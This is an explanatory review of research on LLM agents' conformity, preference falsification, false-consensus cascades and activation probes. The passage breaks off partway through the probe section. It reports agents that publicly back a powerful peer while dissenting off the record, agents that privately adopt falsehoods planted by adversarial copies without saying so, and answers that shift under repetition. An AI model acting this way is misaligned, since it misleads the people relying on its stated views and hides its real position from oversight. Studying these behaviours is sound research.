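When six peers each tell a model "The answer is B", the model may change its answer because six speakers agree or because it has read the same answer six times. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated these two effects by removing the speakers. They first asked a model a question with a known answer. They then inserted six lines asserting whichever wrong answer the model had considered most likely, and asked again. The table shows how often the model abandoned a correct answer, averaged over six models and seven sets of questions.

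| Text before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned (per cent) |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3 |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7 |
| Six numbered people, each giving the wrong answer | 57.4 |
| The wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5 |
| Six named peers in conversational sentences | 66.8 |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4 |

The repeated sentence alone accounted for most of the effect. Attributing it to numbered people made it less persuasive, and even the expert panel added only 12.9 points. When the model answered in its own words without seeing the options, the panel added 2.1 points.

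Models responded more to text that looked like evidence. An extract presented as a retrieved reference was about as effective as the expert panel, at 80.4 per cent. In a separate test on two of the models, the bare assertion overturned 97 per cent of correct answers, but only 52 per cent when a short preface called it an unrelated random string. Hu and Qu conclude that most apparent conformity in language models is informational.

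All six models were small (1.5 to 9 billion parameters), so the exact figures may not apply to the models that developers now use. Some of the changes also look more like confusion than persuasion, because the models abandoned a correct first answer in 25.7 per cent of cases even when the six lines repeated it.

This makes preference falsification harder to detect. A model that gives the majority's answer may not be reacting to a majority at all, and if so, hiding its vote from the others will not bring back its original answer. This problem could affect any experiment that only compares answers before and after a discussion. It doesn't affect the result of the fruit vote, because the named and secret ballots contained the same opinions the same number of times.

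The models also showed little sign of reluctance. On average, they gave the correct answer a probability of 0.90 at first and the wrong one 0.06, but after switching they gave the wrong one 0.92. When asked to justify the change, they usually argued from the question and did not mention the inserted lines. An observer who looks for hesitation as a sign of giving in would therefore miss most of these cases.

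Models sometimes change their answers even when they haven't seen anyone else's. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o independently answer 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. Their analysis covered 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, or 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again in three separate calls, all starting from its own first answer. In one call it only reconsidered that answer, in another it saw the other agents' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

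| Pattern | Cases | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed after reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0 |
| Kept its answer alone, but adopted a peer's on seeing the peers' answers | 960 | 18.5 |
| Kept its answer in both those calls, but adopted a peer's on reading the reasoning | 487 | 9.4 |
| Other changes | 143 | 2.8 |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4 |

Agents that saw the others' answers changed their own in 46.9 per cent of cases. Hao and colleagues use a stricter test, which counts a change only if the agent had kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and the new answer matched a peer's. Only about two fifths of the changes meet this test. Of the agents that kept their answer when alone, 29.3 per cent switched to a peer's answer after seeing the others' answers.

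Even that figure is probably somewhat high as an estimate of peer influence. On another set of questions, two identical calls to the model with no peers involved gave different answers 22.4 per cent of the time. An agent that kept its answer once might therefore have changed it on the next call without peer influence, and the peers' answers are the most likely alternatives. Other models differ greatly from GPT-4o. Reconsidering alone changed 11.9 per cent of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answers on the main set of questions and 74.1 per cent of Qwen3-Plus's.

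Of the 960 agents that gave in and adopted a peer's answer, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out at group level. The majority vote was right 77.35 per cent of the time whether the agents had reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning, although reading one another's reasoning used 57 per cent more tokens.

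### Agreement that disappears off the record

*What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* measured how often agents' public and off-the-record answers differ, using ten models and three invented workplaces. Two copies of a model discussed whether to submit a manuscript, promote a colleague or endorse a climate bill. One played a junior role, such as an early-career researcher, and the other a more powerful one, such as a senior coauthor. At each turn, an agent answered first off the record and then in public, and only the public answer entered the discussion. Both answers began with one of two labels, such as "submit now" or "delay submission".

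Each scenario came in five versions. One added nothing to the roles, two gave the junior agent further reasons to stand by its own position, and two made it advantageous to agree. In the manuscript dispute, for example, the senior coauthor had once praised the junior one's rigour in front of important colleagues in one version, and would soon chair the junior one's tenure committee in the other. With five repeats of each combination, there were 750 discussions of five rounds each.

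The junior agent's public and off-the-record labels differed in 2.8 per cent of turns when the scenario added no pressure, and in 39.9 per cent when agreement was advantageous. They differed in only 0.5 per cent when the added text supported the agent's own position, so neither the longer prompt nor the invitation to speak off the record explains the gap. The senior agent, which was not under this pressure, contradicted itself in 0.6 per cent of turns.

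Models varied widely around the average, as the next table shows. Each figure is the percentage of 75 turns in which the junior agent's two labels differed.

| Model | No added pressure | Past favour from the senior agent | Future dependence on the senior agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.4 | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0 | 30.7 | 0.0 |
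| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.3 | 25.3 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 21.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.0 | 37.3 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| GLM-5 | 5.4 | 82.7 | 53.3 |
| Grok 4 | 0.0 | 85.3 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 | 92.0 | 90.7 |

An agent whose public and off-the-record answers rarely differ may still have yielded to the senior agent. When the junior agent's future depended on the senior one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's public and off-the-record labels never differed, but both sided with the senior agent in a third of its turns. Claude Opus 4.6 sided with the senior agent in 36 per cent of its public answers and 27 per cent of its off-the-record ones, compared with 1 per cent of each without the added pressure. Most of its shift therefore appeared in both channels, which looks more like persuasion than falsification.

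Judging from the published rates of agreement with the senior agent, the junior agent agreed in public and disagreed off the record in about 89 per cent of the mismatches under pressure. In the rest, it disagreed in public and agreed off the record. Nearly all of DeepSeek V3.2's mismatches were of this second kind when its future was at stake. One Grok 4 agent insisted on formal criteria in the promotion committee, then said off the record that it supported the candidate out of gratitude to the sponsor. Pressure to agree in public cannot explain mismatches in which the agent agreed only off the record.

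In two of the three scenarios, the prompt also specified the junior agent's own inclination, so an agent that opposed the promotion off the record may just have been repeating its instructions. Such instructions cannot fully explain the gap, because it was largest in the manuscript dispute, where the prompt described the researcher only as caring about both speed and rigour.

The agents' off-the-record views were not always stable either. In the manuscript scenario, one GPT-OSS-120B agent recommended delay, then submission, then delay twice more, each time giving the same recommendation to the group and off the record. In the fifth and last round, it recommended submission off the record but not to the group. If its off-the-record answers revealed a position it held, it changed that position three times in five rounds.

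The forced choice between two labels may also exaggerate the conflict. The agents answered a questionnaire on a five-point scale in each channel. Under pressure, the junior agent's scores differed between channels in 53.9 per cent of pairs, but they fell on opposite sides of neutral in only 6.6 per cent. The questions covered more than the decision, so the two measures are not directly comparable. Still, many agents that reversed their recommendation off the record seem to have expressed milder differences on the questionnaire.

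### False answers that stay out of the chat

*Believed but Not Said*, which found the opposite mismatch, put ten copies of a model in a chat about one factual question, such as who wrote the novel *The Kraken Wakes* (John Wyndham). None, one or three of the copies argued for a false answer, in this case Muriel Spark, over 16 rounds. The others received no warning and no instruction to check facts. After every round, each of the others answered the question in a separate call, and another model labelled what they had said in the chat.

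The experiment tested six models on 143 questions, which were chosen because a screening model rarely gave the false answer on its own. Without an adversary, 0.6 per cent of the ordinary agents privately gave the false answer at the end. One adversary raised this to 44.8 per cent, and three raised it to 60.5 per cent. With three adversaries, the ordinary agents gave the false answer privately more than two and a half times as often as they endorsed it in the chat. The next table combines private and chat responses for turns taken after an adversary had spoken.

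| Private answer | Statement in the chat | The paper's name for it | Share of turns with that private answer (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | rejects the false claim | robust correction | 61.9 |
| true | ignores it or hedges | silent knower or social accommodation | about 36 |
| true | endorses it | performative endorsement | 2.3 |
| false | endorses it | full infection | 34.3 |
| false | hedges | hidden infection | 21.2 |
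| false | ignores it | hidden infection | 36.6 |
| false | rejects it | inconsistent | 7.4 |

Performative endorsement is the clearest case of preference falsification in the table, and it is rare. In most cases of hidden infection, the agent ignores the claim or hedges on it. This is not falsification in reverse, because the agent has not stated the opposite of its private answer. The discussion never required agents to commit to an answer, which is also why many that knew the truth failed to defend it. Their failure to do so still gives a reader of the log a mistaken picture of the group.

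Timing does not appear to explain the gap. The private question came after each round, so an agent could have spoken while it still believed the truth and changed its mind when a later speaker made the false claim. But 87.7 per cent of the false private answers were already false before the round began. The researchers also compared first speakers' statements with their private answers from before the round, and last speakers' statements with their private answers from after it. No message came between the statement and the private answer in either case, and 54 to 56 per cent of false-answer turns still stayed hidden. The labels are a likelier source of error, because the labelling model could miss an implicit endorsement in free conversation, in which case the true gap is smaller.

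The private question was a more serious concern, because it told agents to use both their knowledge and "what was discussed", which an agent might have taken as a request to summarise the chat. The researchers therefore went back to saved discussions and asked agents for the answer "you yourself believe is correct". This reduced the share of false answers in the final round from 58.8 to 53.1 per cent. Disguising which earlier messages were the agent's own made almost no further difference, so the agents were not just staying consistent with what they had said.

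The wording lowered the share of false answers from 69.8 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma 4 and from 67.4 to 57.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but hardly changed it for GPT-OSS-120B and Mistral Small. On average, 86.4 per cent of the false answers remained false.

A third question asked agents what the group had mainly concluded. Agents named the false answer in 61.5 per cent of their replies. Among those that named it, 13.7 per cent gave the true answer as their own, so agents could disagree with what they took to be the consensus. Among agents whose own answer was false, 92.4 per cent said the group had settled on it too. This fits with agents adopting a perceived consensus, but they might instead have adopted the false answer first and then read it into the discussion, as people often do with their own views.

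Ordinary agents seem to have passed the false answer on to one another. An agent had a 9 per cent chance of privately adopting it in the next round when none of its ordinary peers had done so, and a 66 per cent chance when five or more had, with the same number of adversaries in both cases. Contagion may not explain all of this rise, because a more believable falsehood converts more agents to begin with and is also more likely to convert the next one. Agents can also read only what their peers say, and most peers that had privately adopted the false answer did not endorse it publicly.

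Agents that endorsed the false claim in public were much more likely to change their private answers afterwards. To rule out persuasion by earlier speakers in the same round, the researchers looked at agents that spoke first and had held the true answer before the round. Of those that endorsed the false claim, 27.8 per cent gave the false answer privately after the round, compared with 1.8 per cent of those that corrected it. Conceding may help to change an agent's private answer, or agents that were already wavering may be more likely to concede. If conceding does help, preference falsification could turn into internalization, and a private question asked late in a discussion would not detect the earlier falsification. The false answers spread quickly, with about 80 per cent of the final total in place by the fourth round.

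Adding peers gave little protection on average. On the same questions, 39.3 per cent of ordinary agents ended with the false answer in a group of ten with one adversary, compared with 45.6 per cent when an agent faced the adversary alone. That difference was too small to distinguish from chance, but peers had large and opposite effects on different models. GPT-OSS-120B ended with the false answer 45.9 per cent of the time in a group and 83.3 per cent alone, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so 70.7 per cent of the time in a group and 46.7 per cent alone.

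Knowing the answer beforehand did not stop models from abandoning it either. On one set of questions, Hy3 and GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85 per cent of the facts, but with three adversaries present Hy3 abandoned a quarter of the facts it knew and GPT-OSS-120B abandoned four fifths.

### Why the experiments found opposite patterns

*Believed but Not Said* relates its result to research on people, in which minorities tend to change private judgments more than public behaviour and majorities do the reverse. Most of the ordinary agents thought the group had settled on the false answer, so they may not have seen it as a minority view, even though only three of the ten agents were adversaries. Differences between the two experiments could explain the result more simply.

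One difference is the kind of pressure. The workplace prompts gave the junior agent something to lose by disagreeing and little new evidence about the manuscript, the candidate or the bill. A reason to please someone can change a public answer without changing the private one. In the factual chats, nobody could reward or punish an agent. The adversaries only repeated an answer, and Hu and Qu showed that repeated answers persuade models even without a speaker. That text is still in an agent's prompt when it answers privately, so it can change the private answer too.

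The form of the public answer also matters. Workplace agents had to begin every statement with one of two labels, so an agent that wanted to avoid open disagreement had to agree. In the factual chats, an agent could ask a question or change the subject. If those agents had had to vote publicly, many hidden false answers might have become public, and some agents that kept quiet about the truth might have endorsed the falsehood.

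Finally, the private questions differed. In the off-the-record call, the agent was promised confidentiality and often had a role that came with an opinion. In the factual call, the agent was told to consider the discussion, though the later check on wording shows that this instruction accounts for only a small part of the false private answers. Nobody has yet changed the other features one at a time, for example by adding a tenure committee to the factual chat or removing the forced labels from the workplace.

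Both experiments included GPT-OSS-120B. In the workplaces, it had one of the smallest gaps between public and off-the-record answers, but in the factual chats with three adversaries, it ended with the most false private answers of any model. This is only one model, but the result suggests that developers should not choose a model for their groups merely because its public and private answers match, since they may match because the model readily changes both.

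### What a private question cannot establish

A secret ballot gives a human voter privacy, but telling a language model "this response is confidential" adds a sentence to the prompt, which can change the answer as any other sentence can. The control conditions in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* show that the promise of confidentiality does not create disagreement by itself. They cannot rule out that the promise creates disagreement when combined with a story about tenure or funding, which a private confession would naturally continue. The paper therefore treats the off-the-record answers as a second kind of output and does not claim that they reveal beliefs.

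Small changes in wording affect a model's answers even when the question is neutral. Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o a set of difficult science questions, then showed it each answer and asked it to answer again. It changed 8.8 per cent of its answers after a neutral request and 16.7 per cent when told to reconsider. A researcher who used the second wording in private and the first in public would find a difference between the private and public answers that the audience did not cause.

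Asking the question before the discussion and again afterward, with and without the discussion in the prompt, reduces these problems. If the agent returns to its first answer when the discussion is removed, the text was influencing it. If it returns to that answer with the discussion still in the prompt, but only when its peers cannot see the reply, the audience is the more likely cause. Some experimenters instead assign each agent a belief, which determines what the private answer should be but does not show that the agent holds that belief.

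None of this would expose an agent that gives its questioner the same false answer it gives its peers. Detecting such an agent requires evidence from its activations.

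## How withheld dissent becomes a false consensus

When an agent gives the majority's answer instead of its own, its peers read one more statement for the majority and one fewer against it. Each of them then has less reason to object in the next round. If enough agents withhold their objections, the group can settle on an answer that few of its members would have given alone.

Researchers modelled this feedback in people before they studied it in language models. *An Influence Network Model to Study Discrepancies in Expressed and Private Opinions* (Ye, Qin and colleagues, 2018) gives each person in a network a private opinion and an expressed one. The private opinion mixes the person's original view with the opinions others express, which get a weight λ between 0 and 1. The expressed opinion mixes the private one, which gets a weight φ, with the average opinion expressed nearby. A person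 with a higher φ is better at resisting pressure to conform.

Asch's experiment shows how these numbers distinguish persuasion from preference falsification. Let 1 stand for the correct line and 0 for the majority's, and suppose the majority never changes its answer. If the subject gives no extra weight to their current opinion, their private opinion settles at 1 − λ and their expressed opinion at φ(1 − λ).

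| λ | φ | Private opinion | Expressed opinion | The subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.63 | stands by the correct line |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.21 | falsifies |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.18 | has changed their mind |

Ye and colleagues found values of λ and φ that reproduce all three kinds of reaction Asch recorded. But their equations treat every opinion alike, so they cannot show when discussion makes a group more accurate.

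### When a correct minority grows

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, modelled agents that choose between a right and a wrong answer. Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement. In each round it reads the statements of several peers and follows these rules:

- If most of the statements match its belief, it states its belief.
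- If most of them contradict its belief, it states the majority's answer with probability c, the withholding rate. It then also adopts that answer privately with probability a, the internalization rate.
- Whenever it states its own belief, it may reconsider. The probability of this is ρ times the share of statements that contradict it, and reconsidering leads to the right answer with probability r.

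These rules determine whether a few correct agents can win over a very large group that is otherwise wrong. The table shows what happens to 100 such agents in one round, with a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8.

| | c = 0.3 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct agents before the round | 100 | 100 |
| Withhold and adopt the wrong answer | −15 | −40 |
| Speak up, reconsider and end up wrong | −14 | −4 |
| Other agents that the correct statements win over | +56 | +16 |
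| Correct agents after the round | 127 | 72 |

At c = 0.3, 30 of the 100 agents withhold their dissent, and half of those adopt the wrong answer. The other 70 speak up, but they all reconsider because every statement they read contradicts them, and a fifth of them end up wrong. Each of their statements also makes one other agent reconsider, on average, and 80 per cent of those agents reach the right answer. At c = 0.8, only 20 agents speak up, and they win over too few others to replace the 40 that withhold their dissent and adopt the wrong answer.

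In general, the number of correct agents changes each round by the factor

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ, where γ = ρ(2r − 1)

The term ca is the share of correct agents lost to internalization. The net correction rate γ is the number of agents that each voiced objection wins over, minus the chance that the objector itself ends up wrong. The minority grows if (1 − c)γ is larger than ca, which means that the withholding rate must be below the critical rate

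c* = γ / (γ + a)

In the example γ is 0.6, so c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. The table simplifies slightly by ignoring the delay that arises because agents react to statements from the previous round. With that delay included, the minority grows by a factor of about 1.18 a round at c = 0.3 and shrinks to about 0.77 of its size each round at c = 0.8, but the critical rate stays the same.

If agents never adopt the answers they repeat, a is 0 and the critical rate is 1. Even at c = 0.8, the correct minority would grow by a factor of 1.12 each round. In this model, preference falsification delays a group's recovery, but a false consensus lasts only if agents also come to believe what they repeat. Kuran's citizens, by contrast, can stay quiet indefinitely without changing their private opinions, because each waits until enough others have spoken. An agent in this model speaks up with probability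 1 − c no matter how few others agree with it.

If reconsidering leads to the right answer no more than half the time, a correct minority cannot grow even when everyone speaks up. A group that agrees on the right answer keeps it at any withholding rate, as long as γ is positive. Withholding therefore harms groups that start out wrong.

### Measuring the rates in real discussions

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine language models, mainly with a hiring panel of five agents. The panel chooses between two candidates, and the better candidate has more positive findings. All five agents read a briefing with three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also hold two private findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so they count three for the stronger and four for the weaker, and choose wrongly. An informed agent holds four private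 findings for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker, so it counts five against four and chooses correctly. The panel could always reach the right answer by pooling its findings. In each of three rounds, every agent recommends a candidate and may disclose one finding.

The researchers asked each agent for a private answer in a separate call every round. An agent had an opportunity to dissent if its previous private answer differed from the visible majority. The researchers recorded withholding if the agent stated the majority's answer anyway, and internalization if its new private answer also matched the majority. They calculated γ from how often agents that faced disagreement switched from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

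The agents were told to answer honestly, given no instruction, or told to value agreement and avoid friction. They withheld dissent more often as the pressure to agree increased. Across 45 combinations of model, instruction and reasoning setting, the further the withholding rate was above the group's critical rate, the less discussion improved on the initial vote.

The researchers then recorded their predictions and set the withholding rate in four models. When the program replaced every public answer with the visible majority's, discussion lost almost all of its benefit. When it replaced every public answer with the agent's private one, only GPT-4o mini benefited more from discussion. The other three models already gave matching answers in public and private, so there was little falsification to remove.

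This result makes the term "withholding" misleading for many of the models. The estimate of c includes every agent that states the majority's answer after privately disagreeing in the previous round, even if new evidence has since persuaded it. Only the cases in which the agent's new private answer still differs from the majority's are preference falsification, and they make up c(1 − a) of the opportunities to dissent. With c = 0.8 and a = 0.5, that would be 40 per cent.

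On the hiring panel, correct counting can also look like conformity. An informed agent starts with five findings for the stronger candidate and four for the weaker one. If two peers each disclose a new finding for the weaker candidate, that candidate leads six to five, and the agent has good reason to switch both in public and in private. In the estimates, this switch would be counted as withholding and internalization. Mansuri and colleagues' breakdown suggests that this happened often. In models that reason before answering, both the disclosed evidence and the agent's new private answer favoured the majority in most of the rounds counted as withholding. Public and private answers differed mainly in GPT-4o mini and in groups told to value agreement.

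### Where the formula fits and where it fails

The researchers repeated the experiment on three existing sets of problems, adapting them where necessary so that each agent held only part of the evidence. On HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out one option, and on MedEInst, where one finding changes a medical diagnosis, discussion again helped less as withholding rose above the critical rate.

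Agents withheld dissent least on HiddenBench and most on MedEInst, where most private clues are neutral and even the crucial one is weak compared with the shared case description. This suggests that part of the withholding is informational, since agents withheld more when they had less evidence of their own. Instructing agents to value agreement also increased withholding, even though it added no evidence about the answer, so part of the withholding seems to be normative.

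The relationship was unclear on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts from different documents. Agents switched from right to wrong at a higher rate than from wrong to right, so γ was negative in every setting and the critical rate was zero. The formula therefore rules out any recovery from a wrong majority, yet discussion still helped a little. MuSiQue answers are free text, so wrong answers are spread across many phrases and a correct minority can more easily be the largest group. Disclosed documents also stay visible to everyone, and the equations don't account for this accumulating evidence.

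The formula also underestimated how often groups on the other tasks recovered from a wrong initial vote. These recoveries happened when private clues reached the group. The formula also assumes that agents reconsider more when they see more disagreement, but when the researchers shuffled the amount of disagreement in the logs, most settings showed no sign of that relationship. The critical rate is therefore better for ranking groups than for explaining why a particular group changed its mind. It also comes from equations for very large groups, while the groups in these experiments had four or five members.

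Reasoning made discussion less useful. When Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off in five models and reduced it to the lowest available setting in Gemini 3.8 Flash, all six gained more from discussion. Withholding did not change consistently, but net correction rose in every model and internalization fell or stayed the same.

One likely reason is that reasoning models mostly shared findings that supported their own choice. On a panel that starts out wrong, this fills the shared record with evidence for the wrong candidate, so an agent that reasons carefully from that record has good grounds to abandon a correct answer. GPT-4o mini disclosed more of the decisive evidence, though its groups made poorer use of it. A developer might therefore get a similar benefit from reasoning models by having them disclose evidence against their own choice.

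### Sixteen opponents and one open dissenter

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (Yashwanth YS, 2026) tests groups in which most agents start out opposed to the apparent consensus. In one scenario, 20 copies of a model take part in a homeowners' association discussion about phasing out petrol leaf blowers within two years. The prompts give reasons to oppose the plan to 16 of the copies and reasons to support it to the other four. YS ran 100 such scenarios on each of eight models.

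Each agent first gave its opinion in private. Two rounds of discussion followed, with eight randomly chosen speakers in each. A new message then raised "serious concerns about this policy" and asked whether anyone else felt the same, and two more rounds followed. YS counted a cascade if public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points after this message. The conformity rate is the share of privately opposed agents whose public statements before the message were neutral or supportive.

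| Model | Conformity with the full prompt (per cent) | Conformity without two instructions (per cent) | Scenarios with a cascade (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.2 | 53.3 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0 | 89.3 | 15 |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.6 | 69.1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 86.9 | 66.1 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.5 | 70.1 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.9 | 83.5 | 10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 52.4 | 9 |
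| Kimi-K2.7 | 93.7 | 91.6 | 0 |

YS concludes that pluralistic ignorance emerges in all eight models and that a single dissenter can rarely break it. Part of this result comes from the prompts, in which YS assigned the private opinions, told opposed agents that most others seemed to support the policy, and gave them the goal "Share your thoughts while fitting in." When YS removed the statement about the others and made the goal neutral, average conformity fell from 85 to 72 per cent (third column of the table), so most of the conformity does not come from these instructions.

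Even the reduced prompt probably still made dissent look risky. The template also describes who has endorsed the policy, and YS asked the model that wrote most of the scenarios to write this endorsement so that it would deter dissent. According to the description in the leaf-blower case, opponents could look "anti-environment". The four supporters also kept speaking in favour. But the strength of the endorsement made little difference. Conformity averaged between 80 and 88 per cent at every level, from a casual remark by peers to an order from the top.

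The scoring is also a problem because a neutral statement, such as a request for more information, could count as conforming even though it expresses no false preference. YS classified statements by keywords, such as "harmful" for opposition and "makes sense" for support. In a check on GPT-4o mini, human judgments agreed with the keywords 82 per cent of the time and gave a higher conformity rate, 70 per cent compared with 58 per cent from the keywords. The keywords therefore do not seem to exaggerate conformity, but the check does not show how many conforming agents endorsed the policy and how many avoided taking a side.

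YS also did not report asking the agents for their own opinions again after the discussion. Some agents may have changed their minds by then, in which case their public support was sincere.

### Did the agents misread one another?

Pluralistic ignorance requires members to misjudge what the others think. After the discussion, YS asked opposed agents in three models what percentage of the group privately opposed the policy. The true figure was 80 per cent, but the average estimate was 66 per cent for GPT-4o mini, 49 per cent for GPT-4o and 42 per cent for Kimi-K2.7.

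All three average estimates of opposition are too low, but only 15 per cent of the GPT-4o mini agents estimated that less than half of their group was opposed. Most of them apparently did not think they were in the minority, yet nearly two thirds of the opposed agents in that model's groups conformed. They look more like people who know that others share their view and keep quiet anyway. GPT-4o fits the definition better, since 58 per cent of its agents put opposition below half. The Kimi-K2.7 figures cannot all be right, because the average could not be 42 per cent if, according to YS, only 0.1 per cent of its agents gave an estimate below 50 per cent.

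These estimates also don't show where the error came from. The agents had already read in the prompt that most others seemed to support the policy, and YS did not collect estimates before the discussion began.

If misperception keeps agents quiet, correcting it should help, as it did when Saudi men learned how many of their neighbours accepted women working. YS tested two stronger versions of the dissenting message on four models. One said several others had privately shared the speaker's concerns, and the other said an anonymous poll had found 80 per cent opposition.

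| Model | Own concerns only | Several others agree | Poll shows 80 per cent opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 48 | 64 | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 47 | 36 |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are the percentages of scenarios with a cascade. Only Llama 3.3 70B responded to the poll as a theory of misperception would predict, and even there the vaguer hint worked better. Agents may have doubted the poll because a single speaker reported it, whereas the Saudi men heard their figure from the experimenters. Still, the results give little reason to think that misperception was the main cause of conformity in the other three models.

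Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Consensus*, measured misperception without assigning opinions to the agents. Four agents privately decided whether a case, such as a suspicious bank transfer, should go ahead, be blocked or go to review. They then read comments, supposedly from their peers, that hinted at a wrong decision. Each agent gave a public decision and guessed what the group had privately decided. Across nine models, 56 to 77 per cent of the guesses differed from the private decision of most other agents. Every model's public decisions were also less accurate than its private ones, by 13 to 48 percentage points.

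Across the nine models, those that misjudged their peers more often tended to follow the group less. Qwen 2.5 7B misjudged its peers least often, yet in 42 per cent of all cases it abandoned a correct private decision for the one the comments hinted at. Gemini 3.5 Flash misjudged its peers most often but did this in only 11 per cent of all cases.

When Sheshanarayana and colleagues showed agents the real private decisions, Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy recovered from 29 to 77 per cent. Those decisions also gave the agents three further opinions about the case, so the recovery might come from better evidence as much as from a corrected view of the group. The agents had misjudged their peers because they read misleading comments fabricated by the experimenters, and a real discussion might mislead them less.

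### What a cascade needs

In the human threshold account, a cascade needs people with hidden opinions and a range of thresholds for speaking up, so that each person who speaks prompts the next. Language models also respond to the number of peers on each side. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) found that agents hardly react to a little disagreement, then switch sharply as it grows. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched once more than 70 per cent of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini switched when only a minority did.

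In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) measured such a response directly by telling a small model, Mistral 7B, how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post and asking whether it would share the post too. They put each case to the model 200 times. It shared the post at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 of the 10 accounts it followed had done so, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. With these measurements of the agents' thresholds, which nobody can make in a human population, the researchers could closely predict how far posts spread among 1,000 agents and how many initial sharers a large cascade needed.

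The groups that YS tested probably lacked a spread of thresholds. All 16 opponents in a scenario ran on the same model with nearly the same prompt, so they likely needed to see about the same amount of dissent before voicing their own. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which five of ten agents act immediately and the other five never do, because each waits for nine others to act first.

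One dissenter among near-identical agents might therefore prompt hardly any others to speak up, even if dissent would have spread through a more varied group of models with the same average threshold. YS suggests that simulated societies are more stable than human ones. But Kuran's account predicts that most lone objections fail in human societies too, and the human cascades that YS cites are famous because they succeeded.

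Groups of agents produce cascades when agents can see what earlier agents chose. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents choose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and recommend the ones they liked. They tested 13 models, with 720 agents in each group. In some groups, each agent could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and songs that led early tended to stay ahead. When the list was also sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents choosing independently did, for every model.

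In a similar experiment with people, the songs' popularity moved closer to independent taste over time in 15 of 16 groups. The models did not consistently correct themselves in this way. The comparison is loose, however, because the people heard the songs while the models read the lyrics.

A group can also get stuck on an answer that its members would not choose on their own. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly showed agents everyone's current opinion and asked them to choose between two positions. The probability of choosing the first position closely followed

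P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the first position's lead, from −1 to 1, β is the strength of majority-following and h is the model's own leaning. If β is large and h is small, either position can persist once it has a big enough majority. On one question, 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B consistently settled on one side when they started evenly split, but almost always stayed on the other side if 90 per cent of them began there. Adding 35 agents that never changed their answer also moved the group to a new position, which it kept after they left.

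Committed minorities can have a similar effect on conventions. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) let agents settle on a shared name for something, then added agents that always used another name. Once there were enough of the added agents, the whole population switched to their name.

All of these cascades can occur without preference falsification. The agents in the naming game had no reason to prefer either name except to match their partners, and the other experiments recorded only one opinion or choice per agent. A sudden shift in such a group could mean that the agents revealed opinions they had hidden, or that they persuaded one another.

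To tell these apart, researchers would need each agent's private answer, public statement and estimate of the others' views before the discussion and after every round. *Think-Before-Speak* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to tracking the estimates this way. In its simulated town hall meetings, each agent repeatedly reports what it thinks the prevailing opinion is, how isolated it would feel if it spoke, and whether it wants to speak. Agents that reported more pressure to stay silent were less willing to speak. But these reports are prompted outputs, like any other private answer. They would show that a discussion had created a false consensus only if the agents' estimates became less accurate as they talked while their private answers stayed the same.

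## How a probe reads a position that a model does not state

A probe can look for a position that an agent withholds even when asked in private. It is an ordinary statistical classifier, so its output depends heavily on the examples its builder chose. A probe meant to detect the position an agent holds can easily end up detecting the agent's next word instead.

### From activations to a score

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agent that reviews software releases represents "wait" or "ship" as its answer.

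1. She runs the model on several hundred cases and saves the residual stream at one layer and one token of each, which gives a vector h of several thousand numbers per case. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, use middle layers and the last token of the prompt, because the model computes its next token from the activations there.
2. She labels each vector 1 if the answer is "wait" and 0 if it is "ship".
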